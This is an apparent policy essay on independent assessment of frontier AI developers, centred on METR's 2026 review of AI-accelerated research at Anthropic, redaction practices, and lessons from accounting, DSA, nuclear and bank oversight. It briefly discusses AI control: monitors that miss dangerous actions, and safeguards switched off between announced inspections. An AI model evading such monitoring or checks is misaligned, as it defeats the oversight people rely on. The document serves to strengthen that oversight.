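Trade secrecy is the hardest reason for a redaction to test. An assessor who has worked with several developers may know that a supposed secret is common knowledge among them, but can't say so without breaching its duty of confidentiality to the others. An assessor who has worked with only one developer may not know whether others use the same method. Either can at least ask whether the developer has already described the method in a paper, a job advertisement or a talk.

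A developer can also leave evidence out without redacting anything. Anthropic's February 2026 report had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but METR noted that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests, a staff survey, and monitoring for signs of faster progress. METR did not review whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. Anthropic's summary of the survey did not show its worst flaw, which was that the lowest answer covered everything below 50 percent. An assessor should review omissions as well as redactions, because a report with no redactions may withhold more than one with dozens.

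### The assessment of AI research at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for loss of control because AI systems that help build better ones could speed up progress too much for people to test and control the results.

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people, or roughly six months of work for one person. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

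METR got better access than it had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. According to Brinsa, METR did not try out the unreleased models or ask to. It relied on Anthropic's scores for them and on the date each model became available to most employees. Those dates let METR place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the released ones.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a result that a program or a language model can grade. Most, but not all, of the METR staff involved shared this view. METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

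The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how quickly the score rose before and after October 2025. The last column below converts each estimate into months of earlier progress per year.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate | Months of earlier progress in one year |
|---|---|---|
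| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising | 24 (16 to 36) |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times; 95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8 | 23 (18 to 34) |
| Other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 13 to 35 |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times | 17 |

The confidence interval in the second row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of which models to include and the assumptions about how benchmark task difficulty is distributed. Changing those assumptions produced most of the spread in the third row, and METR said most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

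METR offered two explanations for the much lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its earlier rate, it would be progressing at about 1.2 times that rate without AI's contribution. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

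The interviews suggest how AI might be helping. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more ideas. In informal polls on the company's internal chat, staff estimated on average that the strongest internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, which seems right because developers in its earlier trial had judged their own speed poorly. Even if the polls were accurate, an experiment that takes an hour to write may still have to wait days for computing power.

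METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential information from helping other developers go faster. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR stated that this table and the notes in its text covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

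Anthropic's reason has some merit. If rapid progress in AI is dangerous, publishing methods for achieving it would be dangerous too, so the public as well as the company has an interest in keeping them secret. But the assessment was about acceleration, so nearly all the useful evidence concerned things that might help someone else accelerate. If applied too broadly, this reason could justify withholding almost everything. It is much stronger for a training technique than for a graph showing how fast scores rose.

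Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them on the grounds that the redacted material was commercially sensitive, and added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR reported Anthropic's reasoning without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

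### When a number becomes a phrase

METR's companion review, published the same day, shows how much a small change in wording can hide. Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". As Brinsa reported, the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators.

The public phrase accurately reported Anthropic's best guess, but it would be just as accurate for a speed-up of 1.2, and a reader who has only the phrase cannot tell the difference. The difference matters because a doubling in the pace of progress is part of Anthropic's early warning threshold. The table below shows what a reader could have worked out from three possible figures. It assumes, for illustration, that the estimate's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 and that the speed-up grows by 5 percent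 a month.

| Figure behind "not yet by a factor of 2" | Chance that the true figure is already above 2 | Time until the estimate reaches 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Less than 1% | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 5% | 6 months |
| 1.97 | 46% | 9 days |

Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the real chance would be somewhat less than the 46 percent in the last row, but still far from negligible. A government official who read 1.2 could reasonably wait until spring to meet the company, but one who read 1.97 would want to talk to it that week.

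METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Neither phrase would have helped a competitor train a better model. Anthropic also had the right to redact non-public information from METR's November review, and it left in the figure of 1.97. It is hard to see why that figure would have been more sensitive in August, though it may have been.

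Replacing a number with a phrase can be worse than blacking it out, because a black bar shows the reader that something is missing. If Anthropic had asked an assessor to compare the two versions before publication, as it did with the 2025 pilot report, the assessor could have objected to the phrase immediately. Instead, METR's correction appeared 83 days later.

One rule would prevent most such problems. If an estimate is so close to a threshold that the true value might be on the other side, the developer must either publish the estimate or state plainly that it cannot rule out having crossed the threshold. The developer may use a phrase such as "below the threshold" only when the estimate is comfortably below it, which the assessor can judge.

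METR's own estimate also lost detail as others repeated it. The Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) opens by comparing the company's speed with a year earlier, whereas METR's baseline was a period of about 19 months. *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), a letter to Members of Parliament from Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, gives the estimate as "around twice the rate" and leaves out METR's range. An assessor cannot stop people from shortening its findings, but it can put the range in the sentence it expects them to quote.

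### Ways to disclose more

A developer that will not publish information may still be willing to show it to a smaller group. METR suggested in 2025 that developers could give sensitive answers only to governments, outside researchers or a trusted intermediary. A British House of Commons committee is now testing whether Anthropic will agree to a similar arrangement.

On 27 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's assessment. Anthropic refused on 4 December. White wrote that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that the company continued to assess.

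The committee's chair replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but pointed out that Anthropic could still share the report with the committee in confidence, and asked it to do so by 11 December. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that developers put competition ahead of public safety.

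Byrne's distinction is sound, because Anthropic's stated concern is what competitors might learn, and a parliamentary committee is not a competitor. A leak is still a risk, and Anthropic may also expect other parliaments to ask for the same if it agrees. As a compromise, AISI, which already works with Anthropic and has technical staff, could read the full report and tell the committee whether METR's conclusions follow from the evidence. The MPs would still rely on someone else's judgement, but they would have a second opinion from a body METR does not control.

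Independent scientists could provide more such opinions. A developer and an assessor might agree on four researchers with no ties to either, who would read the unredacted report under a nondisclosure agreement and each publish a page on whether they agree with it. This would add little work, since reading the report takes days, whereas METR's assessment took eleven weeks. It would also address a concern of Cotra, who accepts that readers have to trust evaluators not to lie but does not want readers to have to trust the evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. Much of the redacted evidence in METR's assessment had several plausible interpretations, so readers need to know whether other competent researchers would interpret it as METR did.

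Publishing a range instead of an exact figure works well for quantities such as computing power or the number of agents running at once. "Between 1.8 and 2.1 times" would have given readers nearly everything that 1.97 did. But the developer should not choose the range on its own, because a range of 1 to 2 would be as uninformative as the phrase it replaced. The assessor should check that a reader would make the same decision at either end of the range, or narrow it until they would. If even a narrow range contains a threshold, readers still learn that nobody can tell whether the company has crossed it.

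Other secrets need protection only for a limited time. A training method that gives a company an advantage in November may be common practice by the following summer. The contract could require each redacted passage to become public after, say, nine months unless the developer gives a new reason to withhold it. No frontier developer appears to have agreed to this yet. Evidence released that late is of little use for deciding what to do about the models it describes, but it would let other scientists check whether the assessor had judged those models well. An assessor who knows the evidence will eventually be public also has a stronger reason to be careful.

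The developer and the assessor will sometimes disagree about whether a passage contains a trade secret. At present, the developer's view generally prevails. Their contract could instead name a neutral arbiter, perhaps a retired judge advised by an engineer with no stake in any AI company, to decide each dispute within ten days. If the arbiter missed the deadline, the passage would be published in the form the assessor preferred.

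Arbitration would expose the secrets to one more person, and finding someone whom both sides trust and who understands the material could take months. But the arbiter would probably hear few cases. A company will hesitate to request a redaction on weak grounds if it has to defend the request to an outsider, and an assessor will not want to contest the removal of a sentence it doesn't need.

These methods work better together. A range would have been enough for the central estimate in Anthropic's August report. It might be best to immediately give AISI a detailed account of how AI agents contribute to training, and publish it a year later.

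### A template for the redaction statement

A redaction statement should let readers work out how much of the report they have to take on trust. The assessor can adapt the following eight points, replacing the words in italics.

1. *The developer* had the right to remove *non-public information* from this report. It *could not* prevent publication.
2. It received our draft on *date* and removed *number* passages. We marked each one where it stood, and *did or did not* also find evidence that the developer had replaced with vaguer wording.
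3. The passages concerned *training methods and computing power*. The developer's reason for removing them was *reason*. We *agree* with this reason, except in the case of *passages*.
4. Our finding that *finding* depends on the removed evidence. From what remains, a reader could conclude only that *weaker finding*.
5. The removed evidence would probably make a reader *more worried, less worried or neither* about *the risk in question*.
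6. The developer also refused our requests for *material*, so we could not judge *question*.
7. It suggested *number* other changes. We made *number* of them, and they *did not* alter our conclusions.
8. *Names or organisations* have read the unredacted report. We will publish the removed passages on *date* unless *condition*.

METR's published statements already contain much of this, and the fourth and fifth points would add the most to them. For the November assessment, METR could have addressed the fourth point by writing that its estimate of "about twice as fast" depends on removed evidence, and that the published analysis of benchmarks alone supports only a figure between 1.1 and 2.9.

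The fifth point is useful when a redaction is too sensitive to describe. A competitor would learn nothing useful from "more worried," but a regulator would learn where to look. A developer might object that the phrase would cause alarm without explanation, but it could prevent this by allowing the explanation to be published.

The assessor should agree on the template with the developer at the start, including any points that may prove awkward. Otherwise the developer could try to redact the redaction statement itself.

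### Whether to publish a heavily redacted report

Brinsa complained that in November the public got METR's verdict without the evidence. More generally, critics can object that a redacted report lets a developer take credit for outside scrutiny while preventing anyone else from scrutinising it. The company can tell customers, investors and politicians that independent experts examined its most sensitive data, and few of them will read the redaction statement.

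METR's supporters can reply that the public was much better informed after 5 November than before, even with most of the best evidence missing. Beforehand, it had Anthropic's statement that the speed-up was not yet a factor of 2. Afterwards, it had an independent estimate with a wide but explicit range, a view on how much of the acceleration was due to AI, good reason to dismiss growth in training compute as the cause, and the news that the private report was closer to the threshold than the public one had suggested.

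The value of a redacted report depends partly on what it concludes. An assessor that needs the developer's goodwill has little reason to invent a criticism, but that need could have influenced a reassuring conclusion. Where the supporting evidence is secret, METR's agreement that catastrophic risk from the July models was low therefore deserves somewhat less weight than its criticism, which contradicted Anthropic's public account of its own acceleration.

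White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but this agreement is also weak evidence for the main finding. Chan and Huamani reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that same month, and a company that improves its product twice as fast as before may appeal to investors even if the faster pace worries other people.

Redactions can also weaken a criticism, because a developer that cannot delete a finding may still be able to delete the evidence for it. The assessor then seems to be guessing. For example, someone who wanted to dismiss METR's estimate could cite the figure of 1.4 from the analysis that included other developers, and METR could not reply with the redacted evidence that persuaded it the true figure was higher.

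I think it was right to publish the November assessment, but "partial evidence is better than none" is a poor general rule for an assessor. It assumes that the only alternative to a redacted report is no report. A developer that wants credit for outside scrutiny might allow more evidence if the assessor were prepared to withdraw, but has no reason to if the assessor will publish whatever is left. Each heavily redacted report that an assessor accepts also makes it harder to ask the next developer to allow more.

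The assessor could require a minimum level of evidence in the contract. For every main conclusion, either the public report must contain enough evidence for a specialist to judge it, or at least two outside readers must have seen the full evidence and published their opinions. If the developer's redactions leave a conclusion below that minimum, the assessor would still publish it but label it as an opinion that nobody else has been able to check, and the developer could not cite it as independent confirmation that its models are safe.

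## What other assurance regimes do differently

METR has to negotiate most of its terms with each developer. Older kinds of outside assessment rely much more on laws, standing rules or the conditions of membership in an industry body. Five are useful comparisons because they each have an assessor who returns regularly to judge a whole company, power plant or country.

Accountants audit public companies' accounts. Under Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), auditors check whether very large online platforms and search engines, such as Facebook and Google Search, comply with that law. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the US nuclear industry founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island, evaluates nuclear power plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons. Bank supervisors judge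 whether banks are sound, and in the United States some examiners work full-time inside the largest banks.

| Regime | How a cycle runs | What the assessor may demand | Who pays | What the public sees | What can follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts (US) | Yearly: the company writes its accounts, the auditor tests them and signs an opinion | All relevant records, and signed statements from managers | The company | The accounts and the opinion | Corrected accounts, lawsuits, loss of a stock-exchange listing |
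| Large platforms (EU) | Yearly: each audit covers the period since the last one | Data, staff, premises, computer systems and test environments | The platform | The audit report, minus confidential parts, and the platform's response | The platform must act on recommendations or justify not doing so; regulators may investigate and fine it |
| INPO | About every two years: a team spends around two weeks at the plant | Whatever it needs to see at the plant, as a condition of membership | Plant operators, through dues | Nothing about individual plants | Pressure from other operators, dearer insurance, an appeal to the company's board |
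| IAEA safeguards | Inspections during the year, then a yearly conclusion about each state | Records and access to declared material; more where a state has accepted extra rules | Member states | Summary conclusions | A report to the UN Security Council |
| Bank supervision (US) | Continuous at the largest banks, with ratings at least yearly | Any of the bank's records, and answers from staff under oath | Mostly banks, through fees | Formal orders, but not ratings or examination reports | Orders, fines, limits on growth, removal of managers, closure |
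| METR in 2026 | No fixed cycle: reviews of risk reports, one joint pilot and studies inside Anthropic | Whatever the developer agrees to | Donors, while developers supply free tokens | Conclusions, and the evidence that survives redaction | Public criticism |

METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September under an unpaid agreement, whereas in every other row the assessed organisations bear most or all of the cost. The other assessors are not equally compromised, because the organisations they assess differ in how freely they can choose an assessor. A nuclear operator pays INPO's dues but cannot take its plant to a more lenient institute. US banks have slightly more choice, because a bank can change its regulator by changing its type of charter. The mortgage lender Countrywide did so in March 2007, before its funding crisis that August, and Congress later abolished the agency it had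 moved to. Companies and platforms have the most choice, since they hire their own auditors.

### Auditors who depend on their clients

An auditor of company accounts works out where errors or fraud are most likely, checks how the company controls its money, samples transactions, and asks outsiders such as banks to confirm balances. In a signed opinion, the auditor then accepts the accounts (an unqualified opinion), accepts them with a stated exception (a qualified opinion), rejects them (an adverse opinion), or reports being unable to get enough evidence to decide (a disclaimer). The US Securities and Exchange Commission generally refuses accounts that come with an adverse opinion or a disclaimer, so the company has to resolve the problem.

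The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts in accounts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved. Brundage and colleagues point out that Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen was therefore checking work it had helped to design, and its internal incentives favoured keeping the client happy.

Enron's total fees were about 0.6 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9.3 billion. The firm could easily have survived without Enron, but the partners who handled the account had much more to lose. Accenture's size is therefore less reassuring than it might seem, because the people running its project at Anthropic would have good reason not to lose it.

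Wirecard, a German payments company, failed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. EY had audited it for about a decade. The Financial Times reported that for several years EY did not ask the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the money to confirm the balances, and relied instead on documents from Wirecard and a trustee. This was a failure of basic checking more than of measurement, since nobody disputes what a bank balance is. An assessor who accepts a developer's spreadsheet of monitoring coverage without comparing it with the server logs makes much the same mistake.

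After Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. It barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, made it illegal to mislead an auditor, and required chief executives to certify their companies' accounts. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms with more than 100 public clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years.

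PCAOB inspectors reopen selected audits and check whether the evidence supported the auditor's opinion. In 2023, they expected to find too little evidence in 46 percent of the audits they reviewed. Many audits are selected because they look risky, so the share across all audits is probably lower. An audit with too little evidence may also have reached the right opinion. Even so, accounting has had more than a century to settle its methods, and without the PCAOB few people outside the firms would know how often auditors fall short of them.

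Brundage and colleagues also describe an "expectations gap" in accounting. Many people believe an audit guarantees there was no fraud, while auditors promise only reasonable assurance and have a weak record of catching deliberate deception. An AI assessor can narrow this gap by stating what it did not judge. In its summary on Opus 5.5, for example, METR explains that it did not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds or establish whether the model had particular alignment properties.

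### Two rounds of platform audits

Of the five regimes, the DSA audits are the newest and probably the closest to what legislators might create for AI. Platforms have to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to fundamental rights, public health and civic debate, most of which have no agreed measure.

The auditors have strong formal rights. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces Article 37, which requires platforms to undergo an audit at their own expense at least once a year. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires platforms to give auditors access to all necessary data, systems, staff and premises, including those of subcontractors. Platforms may not influence which tests the auditors run. The audit contract must include a procedure for disputes, and the auditor must attach the contract to the report. Anyone can then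 read the terms on which the auditor worked, which is rarely possible with audits of AI developers.

Under the DSA, the auditor reaches a conclusion of positive, positive with comments or negative on the platform's compliance with each legal duty. The auditor must have "reasonable assurance" in each conclusion, meaning a high but not absolute level of confidence. According to EUR-Lex, the platform must publish the report within three months of the audit's completion. It may remove confidential information from the public version, but must then send regulators the complete report and its reasons for the removals.

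An official at the European Commission considered the first round of audits, in 2024, largely a success and thought many companies were already correcting problems by themselves (Bertuzzi, 2024, *Facebook, TikTok, YouTube were diligently audited under EU digital rulebook, official says*). But Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, studied all nineteen audit reports and found significant problems in how auditors had verified the platforms' transparency practices.

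The first DSA audits were weakest on the vaguest duties. Auditors mostly confirmed that a platform had a documented process for assessing risks, and seldom asked whether it had found the right risks or done enough about them. Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* found that EY had agreed with Meta not to offer legal interpretations. EY copied the text of the law as its test for Facebook and used Meta's definitions where it needed them. For instance, it took "without undue delay" to mean 72 hours in one context because Facebook had defined it that way. EY, KPMG and Deloitte also declined to give an opinion on the design or operation of the platforms' algorithms, although those algorithms are a large part of the risk.

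The auditors withheld some conclusions. EY gave no conclusion on fourteen provisions for Facebook because the Commission was investigating them and might have evidence that EY had not seen. Holznagel finds no legal basis for this omission, which also leaves the public without an independent opinion on the duties that most worry regulators.

X, formerly Twitter, had a less cautious auditor, FTI Consulting, which judged it on the duties under investigation and gave it the first round's only negative conclusions on managing systemic risk. X declined to carry out the recommendations, citing the investigation. For the second round it replaced FTI with BDO, which followed the industry's guidance and withheld its conclusions where the Commission was investigating. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, notes that changing auditors is lawful and that other EU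 rules require it periodically. But by changing auditors, X got rid of its unfavourable conclusions without fixing what FTI had criticised.

This affects how to read the apparent improvement between rounds. KPMG (2026) found that negative conclusions fell from 11 to 6 percent and positive ones rose from 72 to 79 percent. KPMG audits some of the platforms itself, so it has an interest in the regime looking successful. Its three categories also add up to 100 percent in both years, which suggests that it excludes duties on which auditors gave no conclusion. If so, the results look better when an auditor withholds a conclusion where a predecessor gave a negative one. Some platforms presumably did fix problems, but the percentages cannot show how many.

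### Nuclear operators judging one another

INPO's teams combine its own staff with experienced people from other plants. They watch operators at work, interview staff and examine records, then rate the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). INPO keeps its reports confidential, though the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, can read them. The heads of the operating companies learn one another's ratings at a yearly meeting. The industry's mutual insurer also takes the ratings into account, so a bad rating costs the operating company money.

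In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explains why nuclear operators that compete on reputation would accept this. Three Mile Island had shown them that an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, so each had a strong interest in how carefully the others ran their plants.

At Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure seems to have needed the regulator's action to be effective. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote to the company in much harsher terms, and the chief executive and the president left early in 1988.

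At Davis-Besse, in Ohio, inspectors failed to detect years of corrosion. In 2002 workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a large hole through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. INPO teams had visited during those years and the NRC had kept its own inspectors at the plant, but nobody had looked closely at the corroded part of the lid.

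Gyges argues that societies usually let industries regulate themselves only in fields like films and games, where government control would raise free-speech questions. INPO is a good counterexample, but it still supports a narrower version of the argument, because it works alongside a regulator that can close a nuclear plant. METR has no such regulator behind it.

### Counting nuclear material

Under the usual safeguards agreement, a state declares all its nuclear material and the IAEA checks the declaration. Inspectors weigh and sample material, compare it with the records, and install seals and cameras. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly enough material to make a bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. If a state diverts that much separated plutonium, the IAEA aims to detect it within a month.

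This accounting was of little use in Iraq. Throughout the 1980s, inspectors found nothing missing from the material Iraq had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it in buildings at the Tuwaitha research centre, which they had been visiting regularly. The earlier inspections had shown only that Iraq's declared uranium was where it should be, but they were widely taken as evidence that Iraq had no secret programme.

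In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, which more than 140 states have since brought into force. The Protocol lets inspectors visit a wider range of places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples that can reveal undeclared work. If a state has the Protocol in force and the IAEA has enough evidence, it concludes that all of the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use, whereas its favourable conclusion for a state without the Protocol covers only declared material.

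AI assessors could adopt this distinction immediately. "The models Anthropic told us about pose low risk" is a weaker statement than "Anthropic's models pose low risk", and an assessor should make the second only after checking that Anthropic disclosed all of its models.

The IAEA detected that North Korea had under-reported its plutonium separation, but governments could not agree on a response that worked. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion, but the IAEA's samples indicated that it had done so several times. North Korea refused a special inspection of two suspected waste sites, and in April 1993 the IAEA's board reported it to the Security Council. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

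### Examiners inside banks

Dario Amodei compared Anthropic's embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Gyges called the comparison a malicious lie, arguing that bank examiners work for the government and that an accountant with METR's social ties would have to step aside. The evidence doesn't establish malice, but bank examiners do have more power than the evaluators. They have a legal right to see a bank's records. They rate the bank from 1 to 5 on areas such as capital, management and access to cash, and their agencies can order changes, restrict growth or remove executives.

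Even so, supervisors did not prevent the failure of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) on 10 March 2023. SVB had roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It took deposits mainly from technology companies and put much of the money in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. When depositors learned of its losses, they withdrew $42 billion in a day.

The Federal Reserve's review of its own supervision, published that April, found 31 open supervisory findings against SVB, about three times the average for similar banks. Supervisors had not grasped how vulnerable the bank was becoming, and when they found problems, they did not make sure the bank fixed them quickly enough. They had criticised its modelling of interest-rate risk and intended to lower the relevant rating, but the bank failed before they did. The review also blamed lighter rules for banks of SVB's size and a change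 in supervisory culture that made staff want more evidence before acting.

Supervisors had documented many of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses, so access was not the main problem. But there was no deadline after which an unresolved finding automatically led to stronger action. METR found serious faults in Anthropic's risk argument in both March and May 2026, and the published terms don't specify what should happen if the same fault appears in a third review. A developer could agree that any major criticism still unresolved after six months goes to its board, and after nine months to the government.

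Wells Fargo is a better test of examiners who work inside a bank than SVB, although SVB had a dedicated team of supervisors. Wells Fargo staff opened millions of accounts without customers' permission while examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency were on site. The agency's own review in 2017 found that its examiners had known of 700 whistleblower complaints about sales practices in 2010 and had not followed them up properly. In 2009 the New York Federal Reserve asked the finance professor David Beim to find out why it had missed the dangers that led to the financial crisis. One employee told him they had seen regulatory capture set in within three weeks on the job. Rotating METR's staff every year might therefore be far too slow to keep their judgement fresh, and having colleagues outside the building review their conclusions may matter more.

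The aircraft maker Boeing is a more extreme case, because some of its own employees acted for the regulator. Brundage and colleagues report that Boeing had come to certify 96 percent of the parts for its 737 MAX. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In internal surveys, 39 percent of the employees in these roles perceived undue pressure from management. METR's staff at Anthropic at least have a different employer, and assessors with "employee-like" access should never depend on the company they assess for bonuses or promotions.

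### Grades

All five regimes use grades of some kind, which make organisations easy to compare and follow over time. But a badly designed grade can contain almost no information. Under the DSA rules, for example, one negative conclusion on any duty makes the platform's overall opinion negative. Gjorgjiev (2026) reports that every first-round audit except Wikipedia's contained a negative conclusion, and that 19 of 23 platforms received negative opinions in the second round. Yet companies complied with more than 85 percent of the requirements on average in the first round, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*.

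This happens because the chance of failing at least one duty rises with the number of duties audited. If an audit covers 40 duties and a platform has an independent 6 percent chance of failing each, the chance that it fails at least one is 1 − 0.94⁴⁰, or 92 percent. A careful platform and a reckless one would then usually get the same overall grade. KPMG lists only Stripchat as fully positive in the second round and Snapchat as positive with comments, but these grades do not prove that the two were the safest platforms.

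An assessor of AI developers would do better to grade each question separately, much as METR did with Anthropic's main claims in its 2025 review. The grades should include "could not determine", accompanied by an explanation. The European Commission requires such an explanation when an auditor cannot reach reasonable assurance, but the first DSA audits show why it has to be specific. Saying that someone else is investigating would not be enough. Each grade could also carry an assurance level like those Brundage and his co-authors proposed, which measure how thoroughly the assessor looked, not what it found.

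### Inspecting the assessors

Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB, with government-approved standards, to check auditors' work. It could start with a handful of people because there are so few AI assessors. Each year they might choose one METR assessment, read the unredacted evidence and interview notes, and publish an opinion on whether the conclusion followed. The developer would have to share its secrets with the inspectors, but that would mean three more people having access rather than another company.

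The PCAOB immediately publishes the faults it finds in particular audits, but it withholds its criticisms of a firm's quality controls for twelve months and publishes them only if the firm has not fixed the problems by then. An AI assessor could treat security weaknesses at a developer the same way, probably with a deadline closer to twelve weeks because the models change so fast. The developer would have both a reason and time to fix the weaknesses before publication revealed them to attackers.

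Confidentiality can work when a reader of the report has power over the organisation. INPO's readers include an insurer and the NRC, and a bank supervisor can act on its own findings. If METR shows an unredacted report only to the developer that asked for the redactions, the report has no such reader. The DSA addresses this by requiring platforms to send regulators whatever they remove from the public version. A similar rule would have settled in advance whether the British committee that asked for METR's full November report, or a government body acting for it, could see what Anthropic had redacted.

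Banks have one reason for secrecy that AI developers lack. If depositors learned that a bank had a poor rating, they might withdraw their money and cause the bank to fail. Publishing a poor safety grade could hurt an AI developer's sales and share price, but it would not make its models more likely to escape control. So the secrecy of bank ratings is a weak precedent for keeping AI grades secret.

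### Surprise visits and unbroken periods

A nuclear plant usually knows months ahead when INPO is coming and can prepare. IAEA inspectors can make some routine visits without warning. Under the Additional Protocol, inspectors already at a site can also ask to enter another building there with as little as two hours' notice.

If a safeguard at an AI developer is off for *d* days in a year, and an assessor checks it on *n* random days without warning, the chance of catching the gap is 1 − (1 − *d*/365)ⁿ. For a gap of 30 days, four checks would have a 29 percent chance and twelve a 64 percent chance. If the developer knew the dates and switched the safeguard back on for each visit, the chance would be zero for any number of visits. Embedded evaluators could do such checks with little effort by asking, on a day of their choosing, for a list of every agent then running and the monitor assigned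 to each.

Surprise matters less for facts that leave reliable records, because the assessor can check those records afterwards for the whole period. DSA audits must cover all the time since the previous audit, and the European Commission requires auditors to document any duty that a platform broke for only part of that time.

In company accounts, the income statement covers a whole year, but the balance sheet describes a single day, as does the US auditor's opinion on a large company's internal controls. KPMG signed an unqualified opinion on Silicon Valley Bank's 2022 accounts on 24 February 2023, two weeks before the bank failed. The opinion may have been correct. Accounting rules allowed the bank to leave about $15 billion of losses on its bonds out of its balance sheet and disclose them in the notes, on the assumption that it would hold the bonds until they matured. Depositors were relying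 on the bank to survive March, but the opinion was not a guarantee that it would.

METR's November verdict on Anthropic also applies to a single date, since it covers the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July. A single date suits a judgement about capabilities, because a model's abilities stay fairly stable until staff change the model or the software around it. For safeguards, an assessor should attest to a period. A check on the last day of April 2026 might have found Anthropic's filters working on contractors' chats, even though they had not worked on those chats for almost a year before.

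### How well the analogies hold

Accountants can agree on what a correct figure would be and how large an error must be to matter to an investor. Assessors of loss-of-control risk have no equivalent standards. If a developer's monitors miss 3 percent of dangerous actions, nobody can yet say whether that is trivial or fatal. A financial auditor can usually express a mistake in money, while an assessor who finds a new kind of deception in a model may not know how much to change the overall risk estimate.

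An equally big difference is that other regimes have more past failures to learn from. More than 450 US banks failed between 2008 and 2012, so supervisors could check which ratings had predicted trouble. Nuclear operators have had decades of small faults to study. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe by escaping its developer's control, so nobody can check whether the developers with the worst grades are the most likely to suffer one. Assessors can partly make up for this by using near-misses, which safety engineers have long treated as early warnings. They could predict how many unauthorised actions each developer will discover in the next six months, then publish how accurate the predictions were. But a developer with better monitoring will discover more, so the count alone would be misleading.

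INPO's form of peer pressure would also be harder to apply to AI developers because they compete directly. The utilities that founded INPO mostly served separate regional markets, so an engineer from one could spend two weeks inside another's plant without posing a competitive threat. Anthropic would be very unlikely to let an OpenAI researcher do the same. But AI developers do share the fear that Rees described, since a disaster at one could lead to strict laws for all of them. They might therefore agree to compare grades from a common assessor even if they would never admit each other's staff.

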